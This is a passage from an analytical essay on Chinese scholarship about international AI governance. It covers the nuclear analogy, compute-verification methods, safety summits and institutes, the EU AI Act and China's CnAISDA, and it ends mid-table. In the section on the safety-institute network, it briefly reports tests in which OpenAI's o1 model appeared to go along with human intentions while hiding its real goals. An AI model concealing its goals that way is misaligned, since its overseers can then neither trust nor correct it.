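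Su and Jia draw on the American environmentalist Denis Hayes to compare how nuclear technology and AI spread. Hayes argued that nuclear power needs a central authority because its free spread would do irreparable harm, while solar power suits loose self-organisation. Su and Jia liken AI to solar power. They argue that nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited set of uses, while AI researchers rely on open-source code and open collaboration, and the value of their work depends on the setting in which people apply it. They conclude that because nobody can fix the uses of AI in advance, its benefits depend on wide distribution.

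They then distinguish two kinds of risk. Nuclear risk is a problem of unequal information (信息不对称), because a regulator knows what the danger is but not where it is. AI risk is a problem of "shared ignorance" (共同无知), because no one can foresee what the harm will be or where it will occur. This ignorance also makes it harder for rivals to cooperate. Nuclear powers could work together against proliferation while competing because they agreed on what they had to prevent, and AI powers have no such agreed minimum.

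From these two premises Su and Jia infer that central control does not fit AI. They add that governments already regulate it in varied ways, with tools such as risk classification, audits and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. The result is a regime complex rather than a single authority. Their comparison comes down to three rows:

| | Nuclear technology | AI |
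|---|---|---|
| How people produce it | In a few concentrated places, for a limited range of uses | Through open source and loose self-organisation, so it spreads more easily |
| What risk it creates | A known danger in an unknown place (unequal information) | Scattered dangers that nobody can foresee (shared ignorance) |
| How governments control it | Through a central authority | Through a regime complex, with large differences between countries |

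These scholars expect that if governments ignore these differences, strict control would close off open development, slowing innovation and widening the AI divide (智能鸿沟), the gap between countries in computing power, models, skills and benefits from AI. They also expect such control to miss the most serious AI risks, because those do not arise in the way nuclear risks do.

### Testing the premises

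The premise about diffusion overlooks how differently AI training and released models spread. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* notes that a handful of countries develop the advanced systems and chips, while access to many models crosses borders easily. Hayes's solar panel is a good comparison for a model that anyone can download, but a frontier training run is more like a reactor, since it needs a large site, a great deal of electricity and equipment that few companies can afford.

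However, concentration at the training stage delays the spread of capabilities only briefly. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, they trailed closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months in October 2026. The best of them was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which an agency covering only American laboratories would miss. This supports Su and Jia on how fast capabilities spread, but it also gives supporters of an agency a reason to inspect training, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

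Su and Jia's term, shared ignorance, describes some AI risks better than others. Regulators already know to worry that a model might help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid. They don't know what unreleased models can do, but the companies largely do. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." This is unequal information in Su and Jia's sense, and inspection is the usual remedy. Shared ignorance better describes loss of control, since even developers cannot be sure how a much more capable system would behave. But not knowing what might go wrong is a reason to gather information, and an inspectorate is one way to do so. Su and Jia instead recommend learning to live with the uncertainty.

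The premise about control has the weakest support. The variety of national rules shows that no central authority exists, not that none would work. Nuclear governance is also less unified than the table suggests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls on nuclear equipment are run by states and arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and that the IAEA does not enforce them. Su and Jia name the IAEA only once in their main text, when they report Guterres's proposal, and do not examine how its inspectors work.

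### What an inspector could check

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to around 4 per cent for reactor fuel, and the same machines can raise it to the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The inspector therefore has to establish that the operator made only fuel.

Suppose the operator declares 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If the product is 4 per cent uranium-235 and the waste 0.25 per cent, the plant should produce about 123 kilograms of product, containing 4.9 kilograms of uranium-235, and 877 kilograms of waste, containing 2.2 kilograms. The inspector weighs and samples both. If there are only 100 kilograms of product, 23 kilograms of uranium are missing, and the operator has to explain where they went.

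*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists the methods the IAEA uses in addition to the accounts: visits to declared sites, cameras and motion detectors that work between visits, satellite images, and environmental samples that can reveal undeclared nuclear material. The IAEA uncovered Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities in the early 2000s, and in the 1990s it found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. Detection did not stop North Korea's programme, and the country later left the treaty.

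Inspectors could also visit data centres to count the chips, check their identifiers, look for signs of tampering, and compare the site's expected electricity use with its actual use, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. If an operator declares 100,000 chips that need one kilowatt each, cooling included, the site should draw 100 megawatts. A reading of 130 megawatts would suggest about 30,000 undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a check borrowed from nuclear practice, visiting during construction to make sure the building has no hidden rooms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says inspectors could do much of this now, but that the work is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

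These checks establish how many chips a site has and how heavily they are used, but not what they are computing. Chips that answer customers' questions can also train a new model, and computation, unlike nuclear work, leaves no particles for inspectors to collect. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that they could run existing models but not train large ones. All these methods would be harder to apply if developers spread training over many small sites.

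Many proposals therefore rely on a computing threshold, measured in total operations per training run. A site with 10,000 chips, each completing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days.

The IAEA takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as the amount from which a state might make a bomb, and better software does not reduce that amount much. But the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls whenever developers find better methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026).

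IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Trained on Less Than 10²⁶ FLOPs") reported within a day that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss strong models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it backed California's frontier AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

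At the lower figure, the site with 10,000 chips would cross the line in under twelve days, and a site with 1,000 chips would cross it in 116 days. Inspectors would have to visit smaller sites, and visit more often, so labour would become a problem. The rules would also cover more companies. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected that a 10²⁵ cutoff could burden smaller developers, and said it is about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

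Sacks's figure and Anthropic's can both be right, because Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶, and guessed that newer training methods cut the requirement to about a third. If that gain recurred every year, a model that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations now would need 10²⁶ after one year and less than 4 × 10²⁴ after four, well under even the lower threshold.

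This supports Su and Jia's position, but not their emphasis on open source, since Anthropic improved its methods inside a closed company. It does fit their observation that computing power became a bottleneck only after large language models appeared, from which they conclude that nobody can predict what resources AI will need.

An inspectorate could use tools other than thresholds. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide their computing power between uses, and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, 64 per cent goes to research on making models more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. Kaplan discusses a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own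 risk teams have.

All three require access to a company's internal records, which counting chips does not, and governments and companies have resisted such access before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms-control agreements during the Cold War, and American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons to protect their trade secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites both cases but still favours trial inspections of data centres. To keep working as training gets cheaper, an inspectorate would probably have to be more intrusive than one that only counts hardware.

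### Two errors

Su and Jia also attribute the appeal of the nuclear comparison partly to professional habit. Scholars had already applied nuclear analogies to cyber weapons and drones, and several of the best-known Western writers on AI and security, among them Michael Horowitz, Edward Geist and Kenneth Payne, had worked on nuclear questions for years. The two subjects also overlap, because AI might weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

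Su and Jia call one resulting mistake the "disruptive technology" error (颠覆性技术误区), in which people class AI with nuclear technology because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. They describe the analogy as based on this shared difference, which reveals little about how either technology works.

They think the error has practical effects. The comparison helped persuade the public that AI is revolutionary. It also encourages securitization (安全化), the treatment of an issue as a security threat, which justifies exceptional measures. Their example is the dispute over whether companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek should release their models openly, which opponents argue would give adversaries a national-security asset. Finally, a country that concentrates its resources on AI may miss whatever comes next. Few people before 2022 foresaw how important AI would become, and Su and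 Jia doubt that anyone will predict its successor any better.

The link between the nuclear analogy and securitization is looser than Su and Jia suggest, since governments restrict exports of many technologies that nobody compares to the atom bomb. Their advice is also hard to reconcile with their thesis. They say that a non-proliferation approach would target AI's final forms and functions, and that regulators should instead target the important components that allow the technology to spread. Yet a few pages later they write that nuclear governance concentrates on raw materials and facilities, which are components too. For frontier training the obvious component is the advanced chip, so on this point Su and Jia are closer to Western proposals for governing AI through computing power than the rest of their article implies.

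The "Cold War" error (冷战误区) is to treat US-China relations as a repeat of US-Soviet relations. Su and Jia argue that the Cold War was a zero-sum contest between two blocs with almost no economic ties, while China and the United States depend on each other's supply chains in a world with several centres of power. Nuclear rules also followed scares such as the Cuban missile crisis, and AI had produced nothing comparable when they wrote.

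Su and Jia fear that comparing AI to nuclear weapons would make matters worse, because countries that remember how the Non-Proliferation Treaty froze the position of latecomers might race to build advanced AI before similar rules shut them out. Resentment of the treaty does exist. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), states without nuclear weapons have consistently contested an arrangement that lets the five permanent members of the Security Council keep such weapons but bars others from acquiring them. China is one of the five, which Su and Jia do not mention.

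These scholars leave out the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain over AI, such as the one Stafford and Trager describe, could address part of the worry about the AI divide if the leading states kept their promises.

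### The chip-diffusion rule and DeepSeek

Su and Jia's main evidence on policy is the export-control framework for AI diffusion that the United States issued in January 2025. By their account, it cut off China, Russia, North Korea and other countries from all advanced AI chips, model weights and cloud services. They regard it as Cold War bloc politics applied to a technology that spreads across blocs, and predict that the targeted countries will replace American products with their own. Their example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open models drew worldwide attention that month. They concede that DeepSeek does not necessarily show that China has broken through the American blockade, but argue that its open-source approach makes the blockade ineffective.

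The rule was a poor test. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so nobody could observe its effects. The rule was also narrower than Su and Jia suggest, because its controls on model weights did not cover openly published models. DeepSeek's releases show that a finished model can spread freely, but not how much a chip shortage slows the training of the next one, which is what chip controls are meant to do.

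The larger difficulty is that an export control differs from an international agency. The United States wrote the rule alone to deny chips to rivals, whereas Kissinger and Allison proposed that China and the United States negotiate limits that applied to both. The rule's failure is therefore weak evidence that an inspectorate accepted by both sides would fail. But the rule does affect whether China would accept one, because Chinese officials who have just watched Washington cut off chips have less reason to trust it with inspections.

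Su and Jia also claim that some people choose the nuclear analogy because it supports a policy they already want. Drawing on two American scholars of war, Jack Levy and William Thompson, they distinguish these people from those who sincerely learn from history. They accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War analogy to mobilise voters and justify a hard line on China, but they cite no speech or document as evidence. The accusation also does not fit everyone who uses the comparison, since Kissinger and Allison used it to argue for talks with Beijing.

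The analogies Su and Jia prefer could be open to the same suspicion. They liken AI to the internet and biotechnology because it is decentralised, to aspartame and polyethylene because it goes into other products, and to electricity and the steam engine because it has so many uses. For governance they suggest food safety, where standards are numerous and varied. They offer several comparisons to show that no single technology fits. But they also advise experts who speak to the public to choose analogies that do not cause panic. This means choosing an analogy for its effect on an audience, whereas under Gentner's test, which they endorse earlier, an analogy should be judged by whether the underlying structures match. Food safety is also an odd model given their distrust of inspection, since food inspectors visit factories and can shut them down.

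### Critics and borrowers in both countries

Su and Jia draw much of their case from American writers such as Hayes, Ding and Gentner, and Western critics had made similar objections before them. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson list three objections from critics such as Drexel, Depp and Stewart: AI's paths to disaster are less certain than those of nuclear weapons, AI spreads more easily, and software is less tangible than uranium. The first resembles the argument from shared ignorance, and the second is Su and Jia's diffusion premise. Another English-language critique, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, concludes that an "IAEA for AI" would copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation" unless its designers found an equivalent of the knowledge on which nuclear safeguards rest.

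David Backovsky and Joanna Bryson, both of the Hertie School in Berlin, accept that AI and nuclear technology differ but still defend the comparison. They argue that all computing is physical and needs space, energy and equipment that governments can control. They point to American chip controls, which already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. Su and Jia treat these chip controls as a misuse of nuclear thinking, while Backovsky and Bryson see them as a sign that such thinking can work. They also note that the IAEA deals with medicine, agriculture and law enforcement as well as power and weapons, which weakens the claim that nuclear technology has few uses.

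Backovsky and Bryson most want to keep the lessons about the IAEA as an institution. Its secretariat has some protection from political pressure, and the agency combines technical skill with political standing. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States before the Security Council over weapons in Iraq. A Chinese scholar worried about American dominance might find that precedent attractive, but Su and Jia do not discuss it.

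*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarship, offers a reply to Su and Jia's use of Gentner. It finds that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that do not depend on similarity. A researcher can study why the 1946 plan for international control of atomic weapons failed without believing that chips behave like uranium. Su and Jia give good reasons not to copy nuclear controls wholesale, but fewer reasons to stop studying them, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that the analogy has prompted useful reflection.

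Chinese scholars also borrow from arms control. In their article on military AI, Zhu, Feng and colleagues review several foreign proposals. One draws on the American decision in 1969 to end research on offensive biological weapons. Another, from Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, combines a treaty limiting intelligent weapons, a non-binding code of conduct and agreements between the main powers on particular weapons. Zhu and colleagues themselves argue that the leading AI states should use the current opportunity to limit their rivalry, agree on military restraint and begin confidence-building measures. They suggest that China and the United States could both promise to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

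Su and Jia attack the view that Soviet–American cooperation against proliferation can guide China and the United States on AI, and they cite this article in a footnote to that view. The page they cite mostly reports what foreign arms-control scholars think. Zhu and colleagues do share the general approach, but they are no less alert than Su and Jia to the differences between nuclear weapons and AI. They write that nuclear weapons showed their destructive power at once, while AI has to be combined with networks, robots or missiles before it can change warfare.

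The dispute between the two Chinese articles is narrower than the footnote implies. Zhu and colleagues write about weapons, and the measures they favour are mostly promises about conduct, which do not require inspectors in data centres. Chinese-language support for an inspectorate with powers like the IAEA's is much harder to find than support for arms-control methods of this kind. Zhu and colleagues are also concerned about verification. They ask how anyone would check compliance with an international agreement that banned poisoning an adversary's data or labelling a military site as civilian, and they leave the question to other scholars and to policymakers.

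## How do Chinese scholars judge the safety summits, the safety institutes and the EU's rules?

In March 2023, Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues drew freely on foreign arms control in writing about military AI. The same month, Zhu and Su Shi published a much harsher account of the forums where Western governments were drafting rules. Their main charge, which recurs in many of the Chinese texts, is that Western governments write the first rules for AI in small groups, and that the countries that wrote the rules then benefit from them for years.

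### Discourse power and the small circle

Chinese authors say that discourse power (话语权) is at stake, meaning the ability to set the terms in which people discuss an issue and to write its rules. The argument, pieced together from several of them, is that a new technology has no settled vocabulary, so someone has to decide what counts as "responsible" or "high-risk" AI, and other governments tend to copy the first workable answer. Officials and engineers then turn the definitions into test methods, technical standards and conditions for entering a market. Countries that arrive later must meet standards written with other countries' companies in mind, or lose customers and partners. The small circle matters because governments outside it cannot object while the rules are still being drafted.

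Zhu and Su Shi begin with the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, welcomed them as the common principles of like-minded democracies. Zhu and Su Shi find the final text close in tone to an executive order on AI by President Trump. The G20, which includes China, then adopted the principles, so in their view American values had entered a document that China accepted.

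NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partnership and the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) had all taken up AI, with plans for shared standards and for military systems that work together. Zhu and Su Shi think Washington was drawing its allies into a contest over both weapons and rules.

Zhu and Su Shi's best-documented case is the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada promoted through the G7. American officials initially opposed it because they expected it to produce overcautious rules and repeat the OECD's work. France's digital minister, Cédric O, told Kratsios that Western countries needed common rules to avoid a Chinese model, such as using AI to control the population. The United States eventually joined, and Zhu and Su Shi infer that it did so because it feared losing its leading role in rule-making and saw a chance to misrepresent how China uses AI.

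The French minister's remark is good evidence that at least one founder had China in mind. The rest of the account is less well supported. Washington resisted the partnership, and Zhu and Su Shi cite no document for their explanation of why it changed its mind. The military alliances are also weak evidence, since none of them claimed to make rules for the world. Kratsios, who welcomed shared principles in 2019, told the New Delhi summit in 2026 that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI.

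The charge also covers "soft rules" (软规则), which are non-binding codes and lists of good practice. In February 2023 the Dutch government hosted a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, with more than 2,000 participants from 100 countries. Zhu and Su Shi noticed that speakers talked more about responsible conduct than about limits on weapons, and they suggest three reasons: specialists had not yet defined which weapons to restrict, technologically strong countries may want to secure their lead before they accept limits on equipment, and a country that first develops the language and methods of "responsible AI" is well placed to lead in writing international norms. For the last reason they cite American officials, one of whom told the summit that the Pentagon had adopted six guidance documents on responsible AI.

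But Zhu and Su Shi also give a more innocent explanation. They write that the United States makes policy sooner than other countries, including its allies, because it has better technology, more management experience and more use of AI in combat. If they are right, its advantage comes partly from having done the work of making policy, and a rival could narrow the gap by publishing its own procedures. During the summit, an American defence official had complained that China and Russia had published none.

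China's own conduct is the main difficulty for the charge that these meetings are a small circle. China accepted the G20 principles, was one of the more than 60 countries that endorsed the Hague summit's call to action, and signed the Bletchley summit's declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. A summit that China was invited to, and whose declaration it signed, is not a small circle in the ordinary sense. A defender of the charge could reply that signing a declaration is not the same as drafting it, since the British hosts chose the subject and the guest list. That is fair, but the complaint is then about unequal influence rather than exclusion.

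The UN found that many poorer countries have stayed outside the main initiatives, so exclusion is easier to show in their case. In *人工智能全球治理机制复合体构建探析* ("Building a Regime Complex for Global AI Governance"), Gui Changni (2024), an engineer at a state centre that tests information security, describes a system in which countries' positions depend on their strength. Gui counts 21 sets of AI ethics rules from the United States, 19 from the EU, 13 from Britain and four from Japan, and concludes that the agenda mainly reflects the concerns of rich countries. Gui also reports that wide membership achieves little by itself. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter have worked with the agency to put it into practice.

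Some Chinese specialists are not hostile to the summits. In the opening article of Fudan University's serial, Li Yan of CICIR treats the British, South Korean, French and Indian summits as new platforms for global governance and lists them beside China's own conference in Shanghai. Li wants "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", with governments starting where their interests overlap most. This makes a limited group a legitimate first step, and the organisers of the Western forums would defend them in similar terms.

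### The network of safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes left China out, so the charge of forming a small circle fits it better than it fits Bletchley. Gao Longxu (2024) expected both gains and harm from the network's first meeting in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("Preview of the Meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes"), which Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published shortly before the meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024.

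Gao takes the safety agenda seriously. The forecast opens with the danger that frontier models could help people make biological and chemical weapons. It also cites reports that OpenAI's o1 model appeared in tests to go along with human intentions while concealing its real goals. Gao expects the network to share test data, staff and facilities, and perhaps to lead governments to recognise one another's evaluations, which would spare companies the cost of satisfying many different regulators. Gao considers uniform global rules unlikely and predicts a layered system, with common rules for the most dangerous uses and local rules for ordinary products.

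Gao predicted that the harm would begin with bloc formation (阵营化), as the G7 countries used common standards, joint laboratories and shared information to build an exclusive technical network. Technology would flow freely within a "core circle", while countries in an "outer circle" would face stricter checks. Even a neutral-looking rule, such as sorting models by risk and setting requirements for each level, could have this effect. The members' own companies would gain a reputation for openness, while developers elsewhere would face more procedures before they could build or use frontier systems. Other countries would then have to choose between the group's rules and developing AI in their own way.

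Gao also feared "governance involution" (治理内卷), using a popular Chinese word for competition in which everyone works harder and nobody gains. Governments that want attention would hold more summits and issue more ethical codes and red lines, without any means of enforcing them. Countries with few resources would copy frameworks they could not carry out. Rival summits on the same subjects would use up money and staff and leave the rules more fragmented than before.

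These two fears are hard to reconcile, because a declaration that nobody carries out cannot shut anyone out of a market. So far the fear of empty declarations has proved more accurate. Gao expected the meeting to discuss agreements with some binding force, but the network still has none. Its founders also include countries outside the G7, such as Kenya and Singapore. The bloc could still form slowly, since testers can turn a shared method into an industry standard without a treaty, and Chinese laboratories had no part in designing the methods.

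Gao's complaint about empty summits also applies to Beijing, which holds a yearly conference in Shanghai and issues its own declaration or plan almost every year. The complaint draws heavily on Western critics. All nineteen of Gao's references are in English, several from Washington think tanks, and one is a Carnegie Endowment essay whose title is a question about whether governments can move "from summit pageantry to progress".

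### Regulation as a bid for influence

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest test of whether early rules bring lasting power. The law, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It requires only disclosure for systems such as chatbots, leaves most other software alone, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Legal scholars often expect such laws to spread through what Anu Bradford of Columbia University calls the "Brussels effect". Companies selling in Europe's large market adopt its rules everywhere because making separate versions of a product costs more, and foreign legislators then copy the rules.

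In *全球人工智能治理* ("Global AI Governance") (Feng, Xue and Ma 2024), Feng Shuai and two colleagues at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies treat European regulation as a bid for discourse power. They argue that the EU, Britain and India put security first in AI governance, only the United States puts power first, and China, Japan and Russia put development first. In their view, the EU regulates strictly in part because it is behind in technology and industry. It also hopes to shape AI rules around the world, as its 2016 privacy law did for data. They see the Bletchley summit as a sign that Britain under Rishi Sunak also wanted to lead the world in regulation.

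Feng and colleagues' classification favours China. They infer a drive for supremacy from American strategy papers' references to keeping the lead, but class China's wish to catch up with and overtake the leaders as development. In the same issue of the journal, Yan Shaohua and Yang Zhao (2024) say more candidly that China must compete with the United States for technological leadership and with the EU for the power to write international rules.

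In *欧美人工智能治理模式比较及启示* ("European and American Models of AI Governance Compared, and Their Lessons"), Yan and Yang attribute the two models mainly to domestic conditions. European companies sell across many national markets, so a single set of rules helps them. They accept that the EU should regulate and argue only about how. American companies already have one large market, so new rules mostly add costs. They also have the means to resist regulation, and large technology firms raised their annual EU lobbying spending from 97 million to 113 million euros. Yan and Yang conclude that each model suits its circumstances and that the two do not fundamentally conflict.

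This weakens the charge against Brussels, because a law that European companies need to trade with one another is not mainly aimed at outsiders. Yan and Yang do think the EU also wants to regulate first and have others follow. As an example of exclusion, they cite ETSI, a European standards body that had long let foreign companies take part in its decisions but had recently shut them out of some work. Companies such as Apple, IBM and Samsung were on its board, so this small circle excluded companies from Europe's allies.

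Yan and Yang advise China to combine the two models. China has the large single market that the EU lacks, and an AI industry ready for large-scale use. They want it to encourage innovation first, avoid comprehensive regulation that would hold companies back, and help build an international organisation for AI.

By 2026 Chinese scholars had more evidence about the European law, and some had stopped worrying that it would spread. In the Fudan serial, Yu Nanping and Shu Zhongsheng (2026) argue that the Brussels effect has become a "Brussels mirage", a phrase they credit to the legal scholar Anna-Julia Saiger. They give three reasons:

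- The EU left the detailed technical standards to private standards bodies. The responsible committee has more than 300 experts but little experience with fundamental rights, and it fell months behind schedule. The European Commission then proposed to delay the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.
- Companies resisted. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and European firms including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year pause in the law's main obligations.
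- Other governments chose lighter rules. Japan, Singapore and India did not copy the European law, and the United States set out to export American hardware, models and standards to its allies.

The evidence for delay is strong, but the evidence for a mirage is mixed. The rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned. Yu and Shu dwell on Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice and on Elon Musk's company xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. So several leading American developers, including xAI, accepted a European text on severe risks from frontier models. Heavy lobbying also suggests that companies expect a law to bind them.

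If Yu and Shu are right, early rules bring much less lasting advantage than Zhu and Su Shi thought in 2023. Feng and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that Europe would lose the influence it had won through regulation if it fell too far behind in technology. They also warned that the AI Act could raise European companies' costs by as much as 17 per cent, though their only source for the figure is a newspaper commentary by Feng. Yu and Shu conclude that China should not hurry to pass a comprehensive AI law, but should keep adding narrower rules and invest in technology and technical standards, because power over rules follows from those. They also argue that multinational companies no longer follow European rules by default, now that Washington and Brussels disagree so deeply about regulation.

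### China's own counterpart

If Western forums confer discourse power, the Chinese government has good reason to want a seat in them. In February 2025, three months after the institute network first met, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. They presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute. The fullest account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

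The researchers trace CnAISDA to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. The issue gained standing in China in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Britain and the United States then founded their safety institutes, and well-connected Chinese experts looked for a body that could talk to them and still fit China's politics.

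Three of those experts give CnAISDA most of its standing. Fu Ying is a former vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre that published Gao's forecast. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

Its members are existing institutions, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. The inclusion of one of those two bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, surprised the researchers because it had played little part in international AI policy. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, so its role may be to provide administrative support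 or to represent industry. A coalition lets the government avoid choosing one institution over its rivals. Canada, France and India built their institutes in a similar way.

| | British and American institutes as founded | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government bodies | Coalition of universities, laboratories and ministry research units |
| Tie to the state | Part of the government | Leaders report government support; the exact relationship is unclear |
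| Testing | Evaluate companies' frontier models, for instance for help with biological weapons or hacking | None of its own, though some members test models |
| Research | Develop methods of showing that a system is safe | Left to the members |
| Main task abroad | Work with other institutes | Represent China |

British and American testers can examine a company's model before release and tell the government what they found. CnAISDA had no such role when Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, which is an important difference. Some of its members do run tests, including tests of whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

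Singer and colleagues believe that the experts' concern about catastrophe is genuine, but that the government backed them mainly to take part in the international discussion. The association's naming is consistent with this view, as its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first. Still, the launch showed that Beijing was willing to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, its preferred venue, and in a format Western governments had invented.

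### Fewer Western institutes for safety

Western AI safety policy was changing when CnAISDA appeared. At the Paris summit, China signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Three days after the summit ended, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Singer and colleagues cited uncertainty about the American institute's future as one reason CnAISDA might find it hard to work with the United States.

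These changes undercut the part of Gao's forecast that assumed Washington would lead a bloc built around common safety rules, but they support another part. The renamed American centre also examines foreign models for security flaws, and in September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models were less secure than American ones. A Chinese scholar could reasonably say that the centre is using safety testing in a commercial rivalry, although the flaws may be real.

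When Chinese scholars describe the summits as a Western project, the description fits the first two or three better than the latest. India, a developing country, set the agenda when it hosted the February 2026 summit, and the strongest attack on global governance there came from the American delegate.

The newest group, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is smaller. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. China, Google and Meta did not sign. The United States did not sign either, so this small circle is hard to describe as an American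 one.

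## What does sovereignty mean in Chinese proposals, and why does the United Nations come first?

Chinese scholars who object to small circles usually want the United Nations to replace them, and defend this by appealing to sovereignty. They use the word for at least three claims: that states should have an equal say in making the rules, that each state may choose its own rules, and that each state should control the technology and data it depends on. These claims rule out different Western proposals and sometimes conflict with one another.

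### Equality, choice and control

Gui Changni bases the argument for equality on how risk spreads. Developing countries have few AI resources, Gui writes, but are still exposed to AI's dangers. On this view, a state that bears the risk deserves a vote on the rules. The UN General Assembly meets that standard, unlike the G7, because each of its 193 members has one vote.

This is a good argument for hearing every country, but a weaker one for giving every country an equal vote on every question, because a limit on frontier training would restrict only the few countries capable of such training. The Carnegie paper recommends wide membership for some tasks and narrow coalitions for others, and Gui concedes that certain problems need a restricted group.

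The 2023 report from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies includes the right of countries to choose their own rules. Lu Chuanying and colleagues want an international framework based on broad consensus, on condition that it fully respects each country's own principles and practice of AI governance, a condition they state twice on one page. Feng Shuai and colleagues argue for starting from states because no government stands above them, so no international rule will spread widely unless states, particularly the major powers, authorise it. A government could accept that reasoning and still sign a strict treaty. Lu and colleagues' condition is more demanding, since a framework that must respect every country's existing practice can hardly require any country to change it.

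Existing practice includes censorship. Feng and colleagues list the political security of states with different political systems among the aims of AI governance. The Carnegie paper cites China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which restrict chatbot output related to the "subversion of state power". Such rules need not divide Chinese and Western authors, because OpenAI's founders also wanted each country to decide what an AI may say. The disagreement begins when a government also claims the freedom to decide how powerful a model its companies may train.

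Qi Haotian uses the term "technological sovereignty" (技术主权) for the third claim, national control. Qi describes the view that countries trying to gain and keep this sovereignty and their relative advantage will inevitably compete harder and drift towards decoupling. Qi illustrates this view with the American insistence on staying ahead, but considers it too simple. Gui's clearest cases are also American: the ban on selling advanced chips to China, limits on foreigners who use American cloud services to develop large models, and an order to keep Americans' bulk data out of foreign hands. But China protects its data too, and Feng and colleagues name three Chinese statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

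| What a state claims | Western proposals this rules out | Western proposals this allows |
|---|---|---|
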